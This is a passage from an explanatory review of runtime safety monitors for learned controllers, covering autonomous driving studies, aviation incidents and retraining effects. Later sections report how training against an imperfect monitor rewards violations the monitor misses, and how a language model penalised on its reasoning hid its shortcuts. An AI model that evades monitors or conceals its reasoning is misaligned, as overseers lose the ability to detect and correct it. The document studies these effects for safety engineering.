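In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the network's list of detected objects. Below the speed limit, the tripwire did as well as a car that braked from the start, but above it there were more collisions. The lidar worked perfectly throughout, so the runs tested only a failure of the network and could not reveal a cause that affects both channels.

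The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, and it excludes transparent or extremely reflective surfaces. It also assumes that no message between the two channels arrives late or gets lost. The tripwire's logic also depends on the network, because it brakes only for obstacles the network hasn't detected. If the network detected a truck and drove into it anyway, the tripwire would not brake. The designers deliberately covered only missed obstacles. A tripwire that ignored the network's list of detected obstacles would handle both cases, but it would brake more often.

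### Letting the tripwire use the network's output

The tripwire in *Perception Simplex* brakes too often because it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, proposes letting the tripwire use the lane markings that the network detects. Safety standards for cars and aircraft normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified outputs like these, because an error in the network could then disable the safeguard.

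They try to show when an exception is harmless by drawing the driving software as a diagram, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can spread to another. They then sort the network's functions by their relation to its obstacle detector, the part that the tripwire is there to back up:

- Upstream functions feed the obstacle detector. An example is a program that cleans up the sensor data first. If the tripwire used its output too, one fault could blind both, so the design forbids this.
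- Downstream functions, such as the route planner, use the obstacle detector's output. Sending their results back to the tripwire would create a loop that the analysis cannot handle, so the design excludes them too.
- Independent functions have no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. The design allows the tripwire to use these, and lane detection is the example.

The proof covers cases in which the network misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right. The tripwire then receives correct lane information and still prevents the collision. If the lanes are wrong as well, neither the old design nor the new one offers a guarantee, but the new one is riskier. Let f1 be the chance that wrong lanes alone lead to danger, f2 the chance that a missed obstacle does so when no working tripwire steps in, and f3 the chance that wrong lanes mislead the tripwire. When the network gets both lanes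 and obstacles wrong, the chance of danger is:

| Design | Formula | With f1 = 0.1, f2 = 0.9, f3 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tripwire | f1 + f2 − f1 × f2 | 0.91 |
| Tripwire without lane information | f1 | 0.10 |
| Tripwire with lane information | f1 + f2 × f3 − f1 × f2 × f3 | 0.51 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal. With these invented but not absurd numbers, the added risk is five times the risk of the older design. How much that matters depends on how often errors in detecting lanes and obstacles occur together, which the proof does not cover.

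There is good reason to think that the two outputs would fail together, because in the simulated car both come from a single end-to-end network that reads the same camera images and lidar data. They are "independent" only in the sense that neither feeds the other. That definition allows both to depend on a third thing, so it does not imply statistical independence. Glare that hides the lane markings, for example, may also hide the stalled car. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that no sensor fails and that the lanes are always correct. It defends the second assumption by comparing lane detection to the brakes, which every such design has to trust. But engineers can test brakes against a specification, whereas lane detection by a neural network is the kind of function that the tripwire is meant to avoid trusting.

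Lane information greatly improved the tripwire's results in a small simulated test, with ten runs per design. When the network missed a harmless obstacle in the next lane, the car finished the route all ten times with the network alone. It finished once with the older tripwire, because it kept braking to a halt, and seven times with the tripwire that used lane information. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone and never crashed with either tripwire. The researchers never gave the tripwire false lane markings, so they did not measure the harm that sharing could do.

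The tripwire also sends information back to the planner. When it rejects a manoeuvre, it sends the obstacle's location so that the planner can replan before the tripwire brakes. In a separate simulation, the car finished 29 of 39 routes this way despite a missed obstacle in its lane. This link seems much safer, because the tripwire checks the new plan as strictly as the old one and the link can't pass the network's errors to the tripwire.

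### How many wrong measurements a tripwire can tolerate

A tripwire that has to use measurements that may be wrong may still be able to tell whether the system has crossed its limit. In October 2026 Al-Eryani worked out when this is possible. His example is a simulated mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts traffic between cells and a monitor takes over if a cell nears overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which the operator does not control, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

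Suppose up to q of the measurements may be wrong, by any amount, and nobody knows which. The monitor can reliably judge whether the system has crossed the limit only if the measurements left after removing any 2q would still be enough to settle the question. For example, if one of two thermometers may be faulty and they disagree, the monitor can't tell which is right. With three, the two that agree are right. Tolerating one faulty thermometer therefore takes three, so that removing any two still leaves a reading.

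The A330 met this condition, since only one of its three units was wrong, but its algorithm briefly stopped comparing their readings. Enough good measurements make a correct decision possible but don't guarantee it.

Al-Eryani's result favours simple rules, because a monitor needs to know only the quantity it checks. In a ring of six cells, a monitor that had to know the load on every cell could tolerate one wrong measurement. A monitor that checked only a single cell's load could tolerate two, and one that checked only the total load could tolerate three. A braking rule that needs only a distance and a speed should likewise be easier to protect than one that needs a full picture of the street.

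The result also supports giving the tripwire its own sensors. With two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate only one wrong handset measurement. With three, it could tolerate all six being wrong, because the counters were then sufficient on their own. For a car, this suggests that a tripwire should be able to act on its own sensors alone, and that a separate sensor may add very little if its readings can't be interpreted without the network's data.

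A monitor that doesn't meet the condition can still be safe if it intervenes whenever any possible explanation of its measurements would mean danger. It then takes over more often than necessary, and false measurements can trigger it when nothing is wrong. Unnecessary interventions may be acceptable for a phone network, but one caused the A330 accident.

The proof assumes a linear model of the system and measurements without random noise, although the paper later extends it to limited noise. It deals with deliberate tampering, but accidental faults are usually milder, so a monitor that meets the condition should also cope with them if no more than q measurements fail at once. However, a single cause can affect many measurements. If a designer allows for two wrong measurements by assuming that sensors fail independently, thick fog could still make five lidars wrong at once.

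### Weather

Separate sensors do little against road conditions, such as fog, that can affect both sets at once. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres in clear air to 10 metres in haze, and the formula above would then give a speed limit of about 44 km/h instead of 64. In dense fog the range would be one metre. The detector needs at least one beam to land on the road in front of an obstacle, and this lidar's beams reach the ground no closer than 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed.

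Fog would also blind a camera, so the car has to slow down as its lidar's range falls. This works only if the car knows how far its lidar can currently see. If it overestimates the range, it will drive too fast for the tripwire to stop it in time. *Perception Simplex* leaves measuring the range to other research.

Bad weather can also affect braking. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 metres per second squared, the limit in haze drops from 44 km/h to about 32. If the tripwire allowed for the haze but assumed a dry road, it would identify the obstacle at the expected distance, but the car would still hit it.

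## Can a simple rule describe the danger?

A braking rule that assumes a dry road can fail on a wet one even with perfect sensors and faultless code. People who trust tripwires think engineers can usually find a measurable quantity that tracks the danger closely enough. Sceptics think that real hazards depend on too many factors for a short rule to capture, and that a rule long enough to capture them would be as hard to verify as the controller.

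### A braking rule and three hazards it misses

Suppose a tripwire has to stop a car travelling at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second. It takes half a second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second squared. The stopping-distance formula gives:

D = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 7 + 14 = 21 metres

At this speed, the rule is to brake if anything ahead is closer than 21 metres. It fits in one line of code, which an engineer could prove correct.

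Now a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. The tripwire triggers at once, but the car covers 7 metres before the brakes act and hits the child at about 44 km/h. It could have stopped in time only if it had already been travelling at about 32 km/h or less when the child appeared. A careful driver slows down beside parked vans because someone might be behind them, and a network trained on human driving may learn to do the same, but the tripwire's rule has no term for people who might be there.

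The rule fails in a different way when the road ends in a drop. The laser beams pass over the edge and hit nothing within 21 metres, so the rule treats the road as clear. An engineer could add a second rule that brakes when no echoes return from the road surface. But a wet surface can reflect the beams away from the sensor, so the second rule might stop the car in the rain.

The third hazard comes from the braking itself. Suppose another car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes a second to react. Even with equally good brakes, it will hit the first car with a speed difference of about 25 km/h. That collision may be worth accepting to avoid hitting a child, but not to avoid a plastic bag. The rule brakes for both because it measures only the distance to whatever is ahead.

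### The low-fuel warning on G-VATL

Littlewood and Rushby get one detail wrong about G-VATL, the Airbus A340 whose low-fuel warning was discarded in February 2005. Only one engine stopped, according to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, the official British investigation (Barnett, 2007). A second began to lose power but recovered when the crew opened valves that let it draw fuel from other tanks.

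The automatic transfer of fuel between tanks had stopped almost eight hours earlier, and from then on each engine could use only the fuel in its own tank. About 27 tonnes remained on board when the first engine stopped, much of it in tanks that did not supply that engine. The control computer in charge should have issued a series of warnings, but Barnett concluded that its outputs had probably failed. The pilots first noticed a problem when the aircraft swung to one side.

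The backup warning came from a separate unit, which triggered when between 704 and 840 kg remained in the tank. At the rate the engine was burning fuel, that would have given the crew at least 20 minutes. But the flight warning computer discarded the warning because one of the two control computers was still sending out fuel quantities and so counted as working. Barnett thought it reasonable to expect a backup to work whatever the state of the other systems, and Airbus changed the wiring and software to allow this. European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners.

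Littlewood and Rushby fault the quantity the rule monitored as well as the condition attached to it. A low fuel level in one tank is a poor sign of a faulty fuel system because it appears late and can have other causes. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Barnett's figures support their point about timing. Seven minutes after the transfers stopped, the first engine's tank fell below its normal minimum of 17,200 kg while more than 5,000 kg sat unused in the centre tank. A rule that compared the two tanks would have triggered more than seven hours before the engine stopped.

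However, the aircraft already had a rule like that. One of the missing warnings was for this condition, but it depended on the control computer whose outputs had failed. The better rule should have been in the separate unit, which had only the cruder one.

### The blanked displays on American Airlines 903

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 lost too much speed while levelling off near West Palm Beach, Florida, and stalled. The computers that drove its cockpit displays treated data as unreliable if a reading changed faster than a set limit, and then reset and tested themselves. The limit for roll angle was 40 degrees per second. The aircraft actually rolled faster than that during the stall, so accurate data triggered the rule.

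According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the captain reported losing the main displays for two to three seconds, which left the pilots with only their standby instruments. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the loss to the reset of a data bus, a link that carries readings between instruments, whereas the NTSB attributes it to the display computers. In both accounts, the monitor did what its designers had specified, but they had assumed that an airliner could not roll so fast. The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset the displays in such an upset.

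It is less clear how much harm the reset did. NTSB Reports (1997), an unofficial copy of the accident record, gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed, followed by poor stall recovery. It does not mention the displays. The aircraft pitched and rolled for about 34 seconds, and the displays were missing for only a small part of that time.

A second protective limit failed on the same flight. Large rudder movements at high speed can overload the tail, so a limiter reduces the rudder's range as the aircraft speeds up. Between 165 and 220 knots, the limiter could keep up with gains of about 2.4 knots per second (NTSB, 2022). During the upset, the airspeed rose by as much as 10 knots per second, and the rudder exceeded its limit for about 20 seconds. The limiter was fast enough for normal flight, but the NTSB noted that rapid speed changes combined with rudder movements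 are more likely in an upset. Both protections were therefore poorly suited to the conditions in which the pilots most needed help.

### Taking the rule from the safety case

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions from the whole system's safety case rather than the requirements of individual components. Critical software usually meets its component requirements, so a monitor that checks them will seldom find anything. The mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. On G-VATL, the requirements for the control computers and for the warning computer contained the same mistake about when a control computer was healthy.

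A component requirement describes a task, such as opening a valve when a tank falls below 2,000 kg, while a safety case includes conditions that must always hold, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel. Engineers can check these conditions without knowing how the controller does its job, so the approach suits learned controllers, which have training data but no detailed requirements.

Littlewood and Rushby add that if the safety case were sound, the monitor would be unnecessary, because the controller would never break the conditions. The monitor is needed because the safety case may be wrong about whether the controller meets a condition. It cannot make up for a hazard that the safety case leaves out, such as a drop in the road.

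### Why a rule's fit is never perfect

Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfection" to a whole design, but how well a rule fits the danger varies from one demand to the next. "Something is closer than 21 metres" is a good sign of an impending crash when a lorry has stopped ahead, but it comes late when a child steps out from behind a van. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat fit as part of reliability, which engineers measure by how often the rule works.

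The difference matters for their bound, pA × pB, which does not cover a poor fit, since the same situation can defeat both the rule and the controller. Their derivation assumes that the rule is right, and they allow for doubts about it separately. One way to make the fit visible is to let m be the share of the controller's failures that the rule does not cover:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × m + pA × pB

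If pA and pB are both 1 in 1,000 and m is 5%, the bound is 51 in a million instead of one in a million. Even if the code were certain to be perfect, the bound would still be 50 in a million. The value of m may well be higher than the share of ordinary demands that the rule misses, because hidden pedestrians are hard for the controller too.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on a neural network that detected pedestrians in simulated driving. The rule required the network's confidence score for anything it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times, and a monitor checking this rule caught 29 of the failures. In 100 ordinary scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms.

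In one scene, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor responded because a person it was tracking had disappeared. In both scenes, the network had already detected the pedestrian. The monitor could not have tracked someone who was hidden from the start.

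In the two failures the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification, not a failure of the monitor, which is the distinction Littlewood and Rushby draw. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue, but a monitor on the road would need its own pedestrian detector to apply it. Catching 29 of the 31 failures is also weak evidence that the monitor's rule describes the danger well, because Yang and Wang used that same rule to define a failure of the network.

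### Mistakes in formally written rules

A rule written in mathematical language is unambiguous, but it can still omit a necessary condition. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (Groote and Volk, 2025) describes a case from the Princess Marijke locks in the Netherlands, which include a flood barrier. An earlier team wrote requirements for the locks and automatically generated a controller from them. The team left out at least one essential safety requirement, so the controller could start engines while the locks were in emergency mode. The team's simulations did not reveal the omission, and they learned of it from Groote and Volk.

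The locks also show how an obvious safety rule can create a danger. Gates may move only when the traffic lights for ships show red. If the same rule applied to the flood barrier, one broken bulb could keep it open during high water. Groote and Volk therefore let the barrier close once the controller has set the lights to red, even if they don't show red. Allowing for broken parts made some formal requirements very long, one of them more than 200 lines. Sometimes nobody had decided what the rule should be. When Groote and Volk asked experts whether the lights could return to green during an emergency, the experts called the question interesting and relevant but didn't answer it.

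A small mistake in a formal rule can also exclude the cases that matter. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a human error in an earlier study would make the verification tool ignore every input above 50. The resulting proof would not cover larger inputs, which may be the dangerous ones.

Independent checking can find some of these mistakes. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, verified the system that keeps people away from particle beams at the GSI research centre in Germany. One team wrote the requirements, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the requirements. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that putting the requirements into formal notation made them less ambiguous, and that verification also helps correct errors in the requirements.

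Language models can now write formal specifications too, but they make similar mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which two numbers had to have no common factor. The model's specification checked only that they were not both even, so a program that wrongly answered 3 and 6 could pass formal verification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), researchers gave models a requirement and faulty code. A correct specification would have exposed the fault, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the programs. An engineer who uses a model to draft a tripwire's rule should therefore test the rule on known accidents before proving anything about the code.

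### Is checking easier than acting?

A braking rule might work better if it included missing conditions such as the road surface, the car behind, parked vans and the edge of the road, but measuring them all would require much of the perception that the learned controller already performs. The tripwire would also lose the simplicity that made it worth trusting. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

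John Rushby argues that "checking is much easier than doing". In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, he gives the example of lane keeping. The controller has to find the lane and steer along it, while the monitor only has to check that there are no obstacles and nothing is coming towards the car. It is also easy to check whether an aircraft's wheels are down for landing, although landing the aircraft is hard.

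Rushby goes too far when he says that such monitors would surely have prevented three fatal crashes of cars with automated driving. In one crash, a Tesla did not detect a truck crossing its path. A monitor would also have had to detect the truck, and Rushby acknowledges that monitors still need to assess the situation, possibly with the same sensors. He also proposes turning whole driving codes and flight manuals into formal rules, though he cites expert systems, earlier programs built from hand-written rules, as a warning. A monitor containing a whole driving code would no longer be a simple tripwire, but Rushby suggests splitting the work among several small monitors.

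Cofer's demonstration falls between these views. A neural network used camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line while it moved along the ground. The safety rule was simply to stay on the runway or taxiway. Checking whether the aircraft obeyed it required three monitors, which used satellite positioning, a conventional image-processing program and motion sensors, plus a selector that chose the most trustworthy estimate. This is much more than one line of code, but engineers know how to verify such algorithms. Cofer deliberately ran a network in the afternoon that had been trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

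Checking is much easier than acting when the danger depends on something engineers can measure directly, such as a temperature, a position or the distance to a wall, but not much easier when it depends on what other people will do next. To judge whether a car can safely pull out at a junction, the monitor and the controller both have to predict whether the approaching driver will slow down. The child behind the van is a similar case, because the monitor would have to judge where someone might appear.

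Engineers can keep the rule simple in such cases if they are willing to forbid many safe actions. A limit of 32 km/h beside parked vehicles would let the car stop for the child in the example, but it would also slow the car when nobody was there. A warehouse robot can work under much stricter limits. At 5 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, it stops in less than a metre, so few obstacles can appear too late for the rule to work. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest for machines that must move fast among people.

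### Machines that cannot simply stop

Even a rule that detects every danger is of little use without a safe response, and an aircraft in flight has no safe state to fall back on. How much harm an alarm can do depends on the response it triggers. On G-VATL, a false low-fuel warning would only have made the pilots check the fuel system. On Flight 903, the response left the pilots without their main instruments during a stall. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong solution for Flight 903. They suggest alternatives such as checksums, which are calculated from the data before and after transmission. A mismatch reveals corrupted data without any assumption about how fast an airliner can roll.

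Cofer's aircraft could slow down or stop while it was on the ground. Slowing shortened its stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A related project on avoiding other aircraft in flight needed a separate avoidance function that could plan a manoeuvre, much like the second controller in the Simplex architecture.

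The tripwire's coverage also depends on how often the fallback succeeds. If the rule triggers in time for 99% of the accidents the controller would cause, and the fallback then recovers the aircraft in 90% of those cases, coverage is about 89%. Engineers have to measure the fallback's success rate in the situations that lead to a handover, which are likely to be harder than ordinary flight.

Sometimes no response is known to be safe. Rushby gives the example of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable. He writes that there was "no truly safe way to fly" and that pilots are told to hold pitch and thrust steady in that situation. He thinks automation could do the same or better instead of suddenly handing the problem to the crew. But such a mode falls outside the usual basis for certifying aircraft, and he warns that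 switching to it by mistake could itself be dangerous.

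## Does further training of the controller weaken the tripwire?

Developers keep retraining a learned controller long after they have finished and checked its tripwire. Sceptics argue that this retraining can lower the tripwire's coverage, the share of the controller's would-be accidents that the tripwire prevents, because coverage depends on the controller as well. Coverage could fall far enough to make the whole car more dangerous, even though the rule, the lidar and the brakes stay the same and a better controller should need them less often.

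### Why coverage depends on the controller

A tripwire's coverage measured on one version of a controller may not hold for the next. A braking rule, for example, works better for a stationary lorry than for a child who steps out from behind a van. Its coverage is an average over the dangers a particular controller gets into, so it depends on how common each kind is. Training is meant to change how often the controller gets into danger, and it rarely affects every kind equally.

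Suppose the tripwire prevents 95% of crashes into stopped vehicles and 30% of crashes with people who step into the road. The table gives invented figures per million kilometres for three versions of a controller.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be crashes into stopped vehicles | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Would-be crashes with people stepping out | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Crashes the tripwire prevents | 82 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
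| Coverage | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| Crashes that still happen | 18 | 14.5 | 21.5 |

Version 2 has much lower coverage than version 1, but the car is safer with it, so a fall in coverage can be harmless. Version 3 would crash less than half as often as version 1 if each drove alone, but when both have the tripwire, version 3 crashes more often. Its training must have made something worse, perhaps by teaching it to pass parked vans faster. The car becomes more dangerous only if the new version gets into more of the dangerous situations that the tripwire handles badly.

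Further training can also raise coverage. If developers had trained version 1 to watch for pedestrians and halved those crashes, coverage would have risen to 88%. Still, a fall seems more likely than a rise, because dangers that are easy for the tripwire to detect are often easy for a controller to learn to avoid. The choice of training data could make the fall larger. Terrosi and colleagues note that manufacturers collect data from their fleets to train their controllers further. If developers pick their examples from a log of the tripwire's interventions, the controller will learn to avoid the dangers the tripwire detects but not the ones it misses.

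### Five stages of one driving network

Terrosi and colleagues found no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor, so they tested for the effect in simulation. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They saved the network at five stages of its training. The tripwire, which used no machine learning, stayed the same throughout. It compared two successive lidar scans to track objects and estimate how fast the car was approaching them, and used the braking distance to determine when to act.

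Each version of the network drove in the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting places in the simulated town with four levels of traffic, and each combination had four random variations. The standard level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Terrosi and colleagues recorded each trip without the tripwire, then replayed the network's actions and let the tripwire brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Repeating the trip with the tripwire on throughout would not have been a fair comparison, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the danger that had caused the crash.

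At all four levels of traffic, the network drove better at the fifth stage than at the second, but the car with the tripwire crashed more often. The table gives crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | Network alone, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Network with tripwire, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Double pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
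| Double vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Double both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The largest reversal came with twice as many vehicles. Over 1,000 km, the stage 2 network would have crashed 690 times on its own. The tripwire prevented about 517 of those crashes, leaving 173. The stage 5 network would have crashed only 510 times, but the tripwire prevented just 306 of those, leaving 204. Further training therefore reduced the network's own crashes by 26% but increased crashes with the tripwire in place by 18%. This increase shows that training did more than remove crashes that the tripwire could prevent. The later network also got into more situations that the tripwire couldn't rescue it from.

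An engineer who measured coverage only at stage 2 would have wrongly concluded that the crash rate had fallen. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the old coverage figures and the new network's crash rates give an estimate of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 31% lower than at stage 2. The actual rate was 0.174, 13% higher than at stage 2, so the estimate was 39% too low.

At every level of traffic, the car was safer at stage 5 of training than at stage 1, with or without the tripwire. But as the network changed, the tripwire's false alarms doubled in the two levels with extra vehicles, from 0.4% of time steps at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5.

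Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. Even at stage 5, the network alone would have crashed about once every two or three kilometres, and the rare failures of a mature car may be quite different. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. All five stages came from a single course of training, and the crash rates have no margins of error. No trip could end in more than one crash, so each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes. With about 600 crashes per figure, the drop in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 is much too large to be chance, but chance could explain part of the 18% rise in accidents.

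In the simulation, the tripwire could prevent crashes but could not cause them by braking hard in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues point out that, because of such crashes, training could make the car less safe in another way. A network might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely by itself but that trigger risky emergency braking.

### The cost of measuring coverage again

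Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the controller and the tripwire together after every change to the controller. This makes a tripwire much less attractive, because engineers can no longer assess it once and then rely on the result.

Measuring the tripwire's coverage also takes more driving as the controller improves, because only situations where the controller would have crashed provide evidence of coverage. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 98%, engineers need about 150 would-be crashes, all of which the tripwire prevents. A controller that would crash once in 100,000 km has to drive 15 million km to produce that many, and one that is ten times safer has to drive 150 million km. A simulator can supply dangerous situations much faster, but only of the kinds its designers thought to include.

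Without new tests, engineers can still say that the car is no more dangerous than it would be with the controller alone, provided the tripwire never causes harm. They can then claim the controller's own accident rate for the car and treat any benefit from the tripwire as unmeasured. Even this modest claim requires evidence that emergency braking causes few accidents.

### Training with the tripwire switched on

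The network in CARLA learned to drive with the tripwire switched off. Some developers keep a safeguard active during training because a robot learning by trial and error could otherwise break itself or injure someone. The controller may then come to rely on the safeguard and never learn to act safely without it.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. The tasks were to balance a simulated pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. During most of the training, a runtime assurance layer replaced dangerous commands with safe ones. In the docking tasks it enforced hand-written speed limits, the most important of which got stricter as the spacecraft approached its target:

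v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × d

Here v is speed in metres per second and d is distance in metres. At 100 metres the limit is about 0.4 metres per second.

After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested each controller 100 times with the safeguard on or off. They called a controller dependent if it did much worse without the safeguard. The results below are for one training algorithm, PPO, and a Simplex safeguard that used simulation to check whether its backup controller could still recover.

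| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with safeguard | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In these experiments, controllers sometimes became dependent on the safeguard. Changing only the random starting point of training could determine whether a controller became dependent, so a developer has to test the finished controller with the safeguard off. Dependence was more common with the PPO training algorithm than with SAC, which learns from stored past experience.

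How the training data recorded interventions helps explain the dependence. When there was no penalty, the data paired the controller's chosen command with the reward that followed the safeguard's correction, so a dangerous command could look like a good one. Recording the corrected command instead did not solve the problem in 2D docking, where controllers trained that way also did worse without the safeguard.

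Penalties made dependence less likely, but those used for docking were small. Each time step with an intervention subtracted 0.001 points, so a hundred such steps cancelled only a tenth of the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later research.

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used a much heavier penalty. Each controller balanced a pendulum, balanced a pole on a cart, or kept a simulated drone hovering. It also chose how long to wait before sending the next command. A safeguard took over if it predicted that the next state would cross a limit. The controller lost 100 points for each takeover, while everything else it did in a step could gain it at most 18.

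The controllers trained with SAC finished with no takeovers in testing. A test run without a takeover would have gone the same way with the safeguard off, so these controllers did not depend on it under the tested conditions. When Haroon and colleagues changed the machine's mass by up to 30% or added disturbances, the safeguard had to make up for what the controllers could not handle, as a tripwire is meant to. PPO again did badly, with its pendulum controllers either sending commands as often as they could or repeatedly triggering the safeguard.

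A controller that depends on the tripwire needs it more often, so accidents can increase even if the tripwire's coverage doesn't fall. If the tripwire fails one time in 1,000 and the controller needs it a hundred times as often as before, there will be a hundred times as many accidents.

### Learning to avoid the penalty

Penalising a controller whenever the tripwire intervenes makes it less dependent on the tripwire, but training then rewards it both for staying out of danger and for getting into danger that the tripwire won't detect. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses these incentives and argues that more training against an imperfect monitor can make an AI system less safe.

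Suppose a car gains one point by squeezing past a cyclist and loses 100 if the tripwire triggers. If the lidar detects the cyclist 90% of the time, the average penalty is 90 points, so training discourages the manoeuvre. At an awkward angle, where the lidar detects the cyclist only once in 200 passes, the average penalty is half a point, which is less than the car gains, so training encourages it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would discourage the manoeuvre at that angle too, but no penalty would discourage it at an angle where the lidar never detects the cyclist.

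The pendulum and docking experiments were not good tests of this, because their safeguards read positions directly from the simulator. The controller had no sensor weaknesses to exploit, such as a dirty lens or an awkward camera angle.

Google has reported a related effect in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which was not part of any released model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that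 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

The Google result concerns visible reasoning, not a hard-coded limit. The model writes the text that the penalty depends on, so it can change the text without changing its behaviour. A car's controller cannot change the distance to a lorry by describing it differently, so the result is only weak evidence about a braking rule with its own lidar.

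Further training matters more for tripwires that rely on the controller's output. The pedestrian monitor that Yang and Wang tested watched the network's own confidence scores. A developer who penalised the network whenever that monitor triggered might get higher scores rather than better detection. The tripwire in *Perception Simplex* brakes only for obstacles that the network has not detected, so a network could avoid a penalty for triggering it by reporting obstacles everywhere, or by reporting a real one and driving on. This is another reason to give a tripwire measurements that the controller can influence only by moving the car.

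### The bound for a possibly perfect tripwire

Littlewood and Rushby's bound, pA × pB, multiplies the chance that the controller fails on a demand by the chance that the tripwire is imperfect. The bound still holds if the tripwire's coverage falls, because it already assumes that an imperfect tripwire prevents nothing. A perfect tripwire handles every danger, so a change in the mix of dangers can't weaken it. The lidar rule in CARLA was clearly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is the controller's own crash rate. The car with the tripwire did not exceed that rate at any stage.

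A quasi-perfect channel, as Zhao and colleagues define it, fails on fewer than some tiny share of demands. This is a weaker guarantee than perfection because it applies to a particular mix of demands, which retraining the controller can change. Suppose a tripwire fails only for obstacles at one unusual angle, which the car meets once in a million demands. If a retrained controller takes junctions differently and meets that angle once in 1,000 demands, the unchanged tripwire fails a thousand times as often.

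Training the controller alongside the tripwire threatens a step in Littlewood and Rushby's derivation. The step is that a fault in the tripwire is no evidence of whether the controller will fail on a given demand. They had conventionally engineered controllers in mind, so the following extension to trained controllers is an inference from their argument. If training penalises the controller for triggering the tripwire, a blind spot in the tripwire can shape what the controller learns. A faulty tripwire would then make the controller more likely to fail, which in the two-urn picture means that drawing a faulty tripwire adds black balls to the urn of demands.

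Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tripwire has a blind spot. If it has none, training produces a controller that fails on one demand in 1,000. If it has one, training finds it and produces a controller that fails on one demand in 20. An assessor who takes the controller's failure rate from earlier projects, nearly all of which had sound tripwires, will calculate a bound of one in a million. The correct calculation uses the failure rate that goes with a faulty tripwire:

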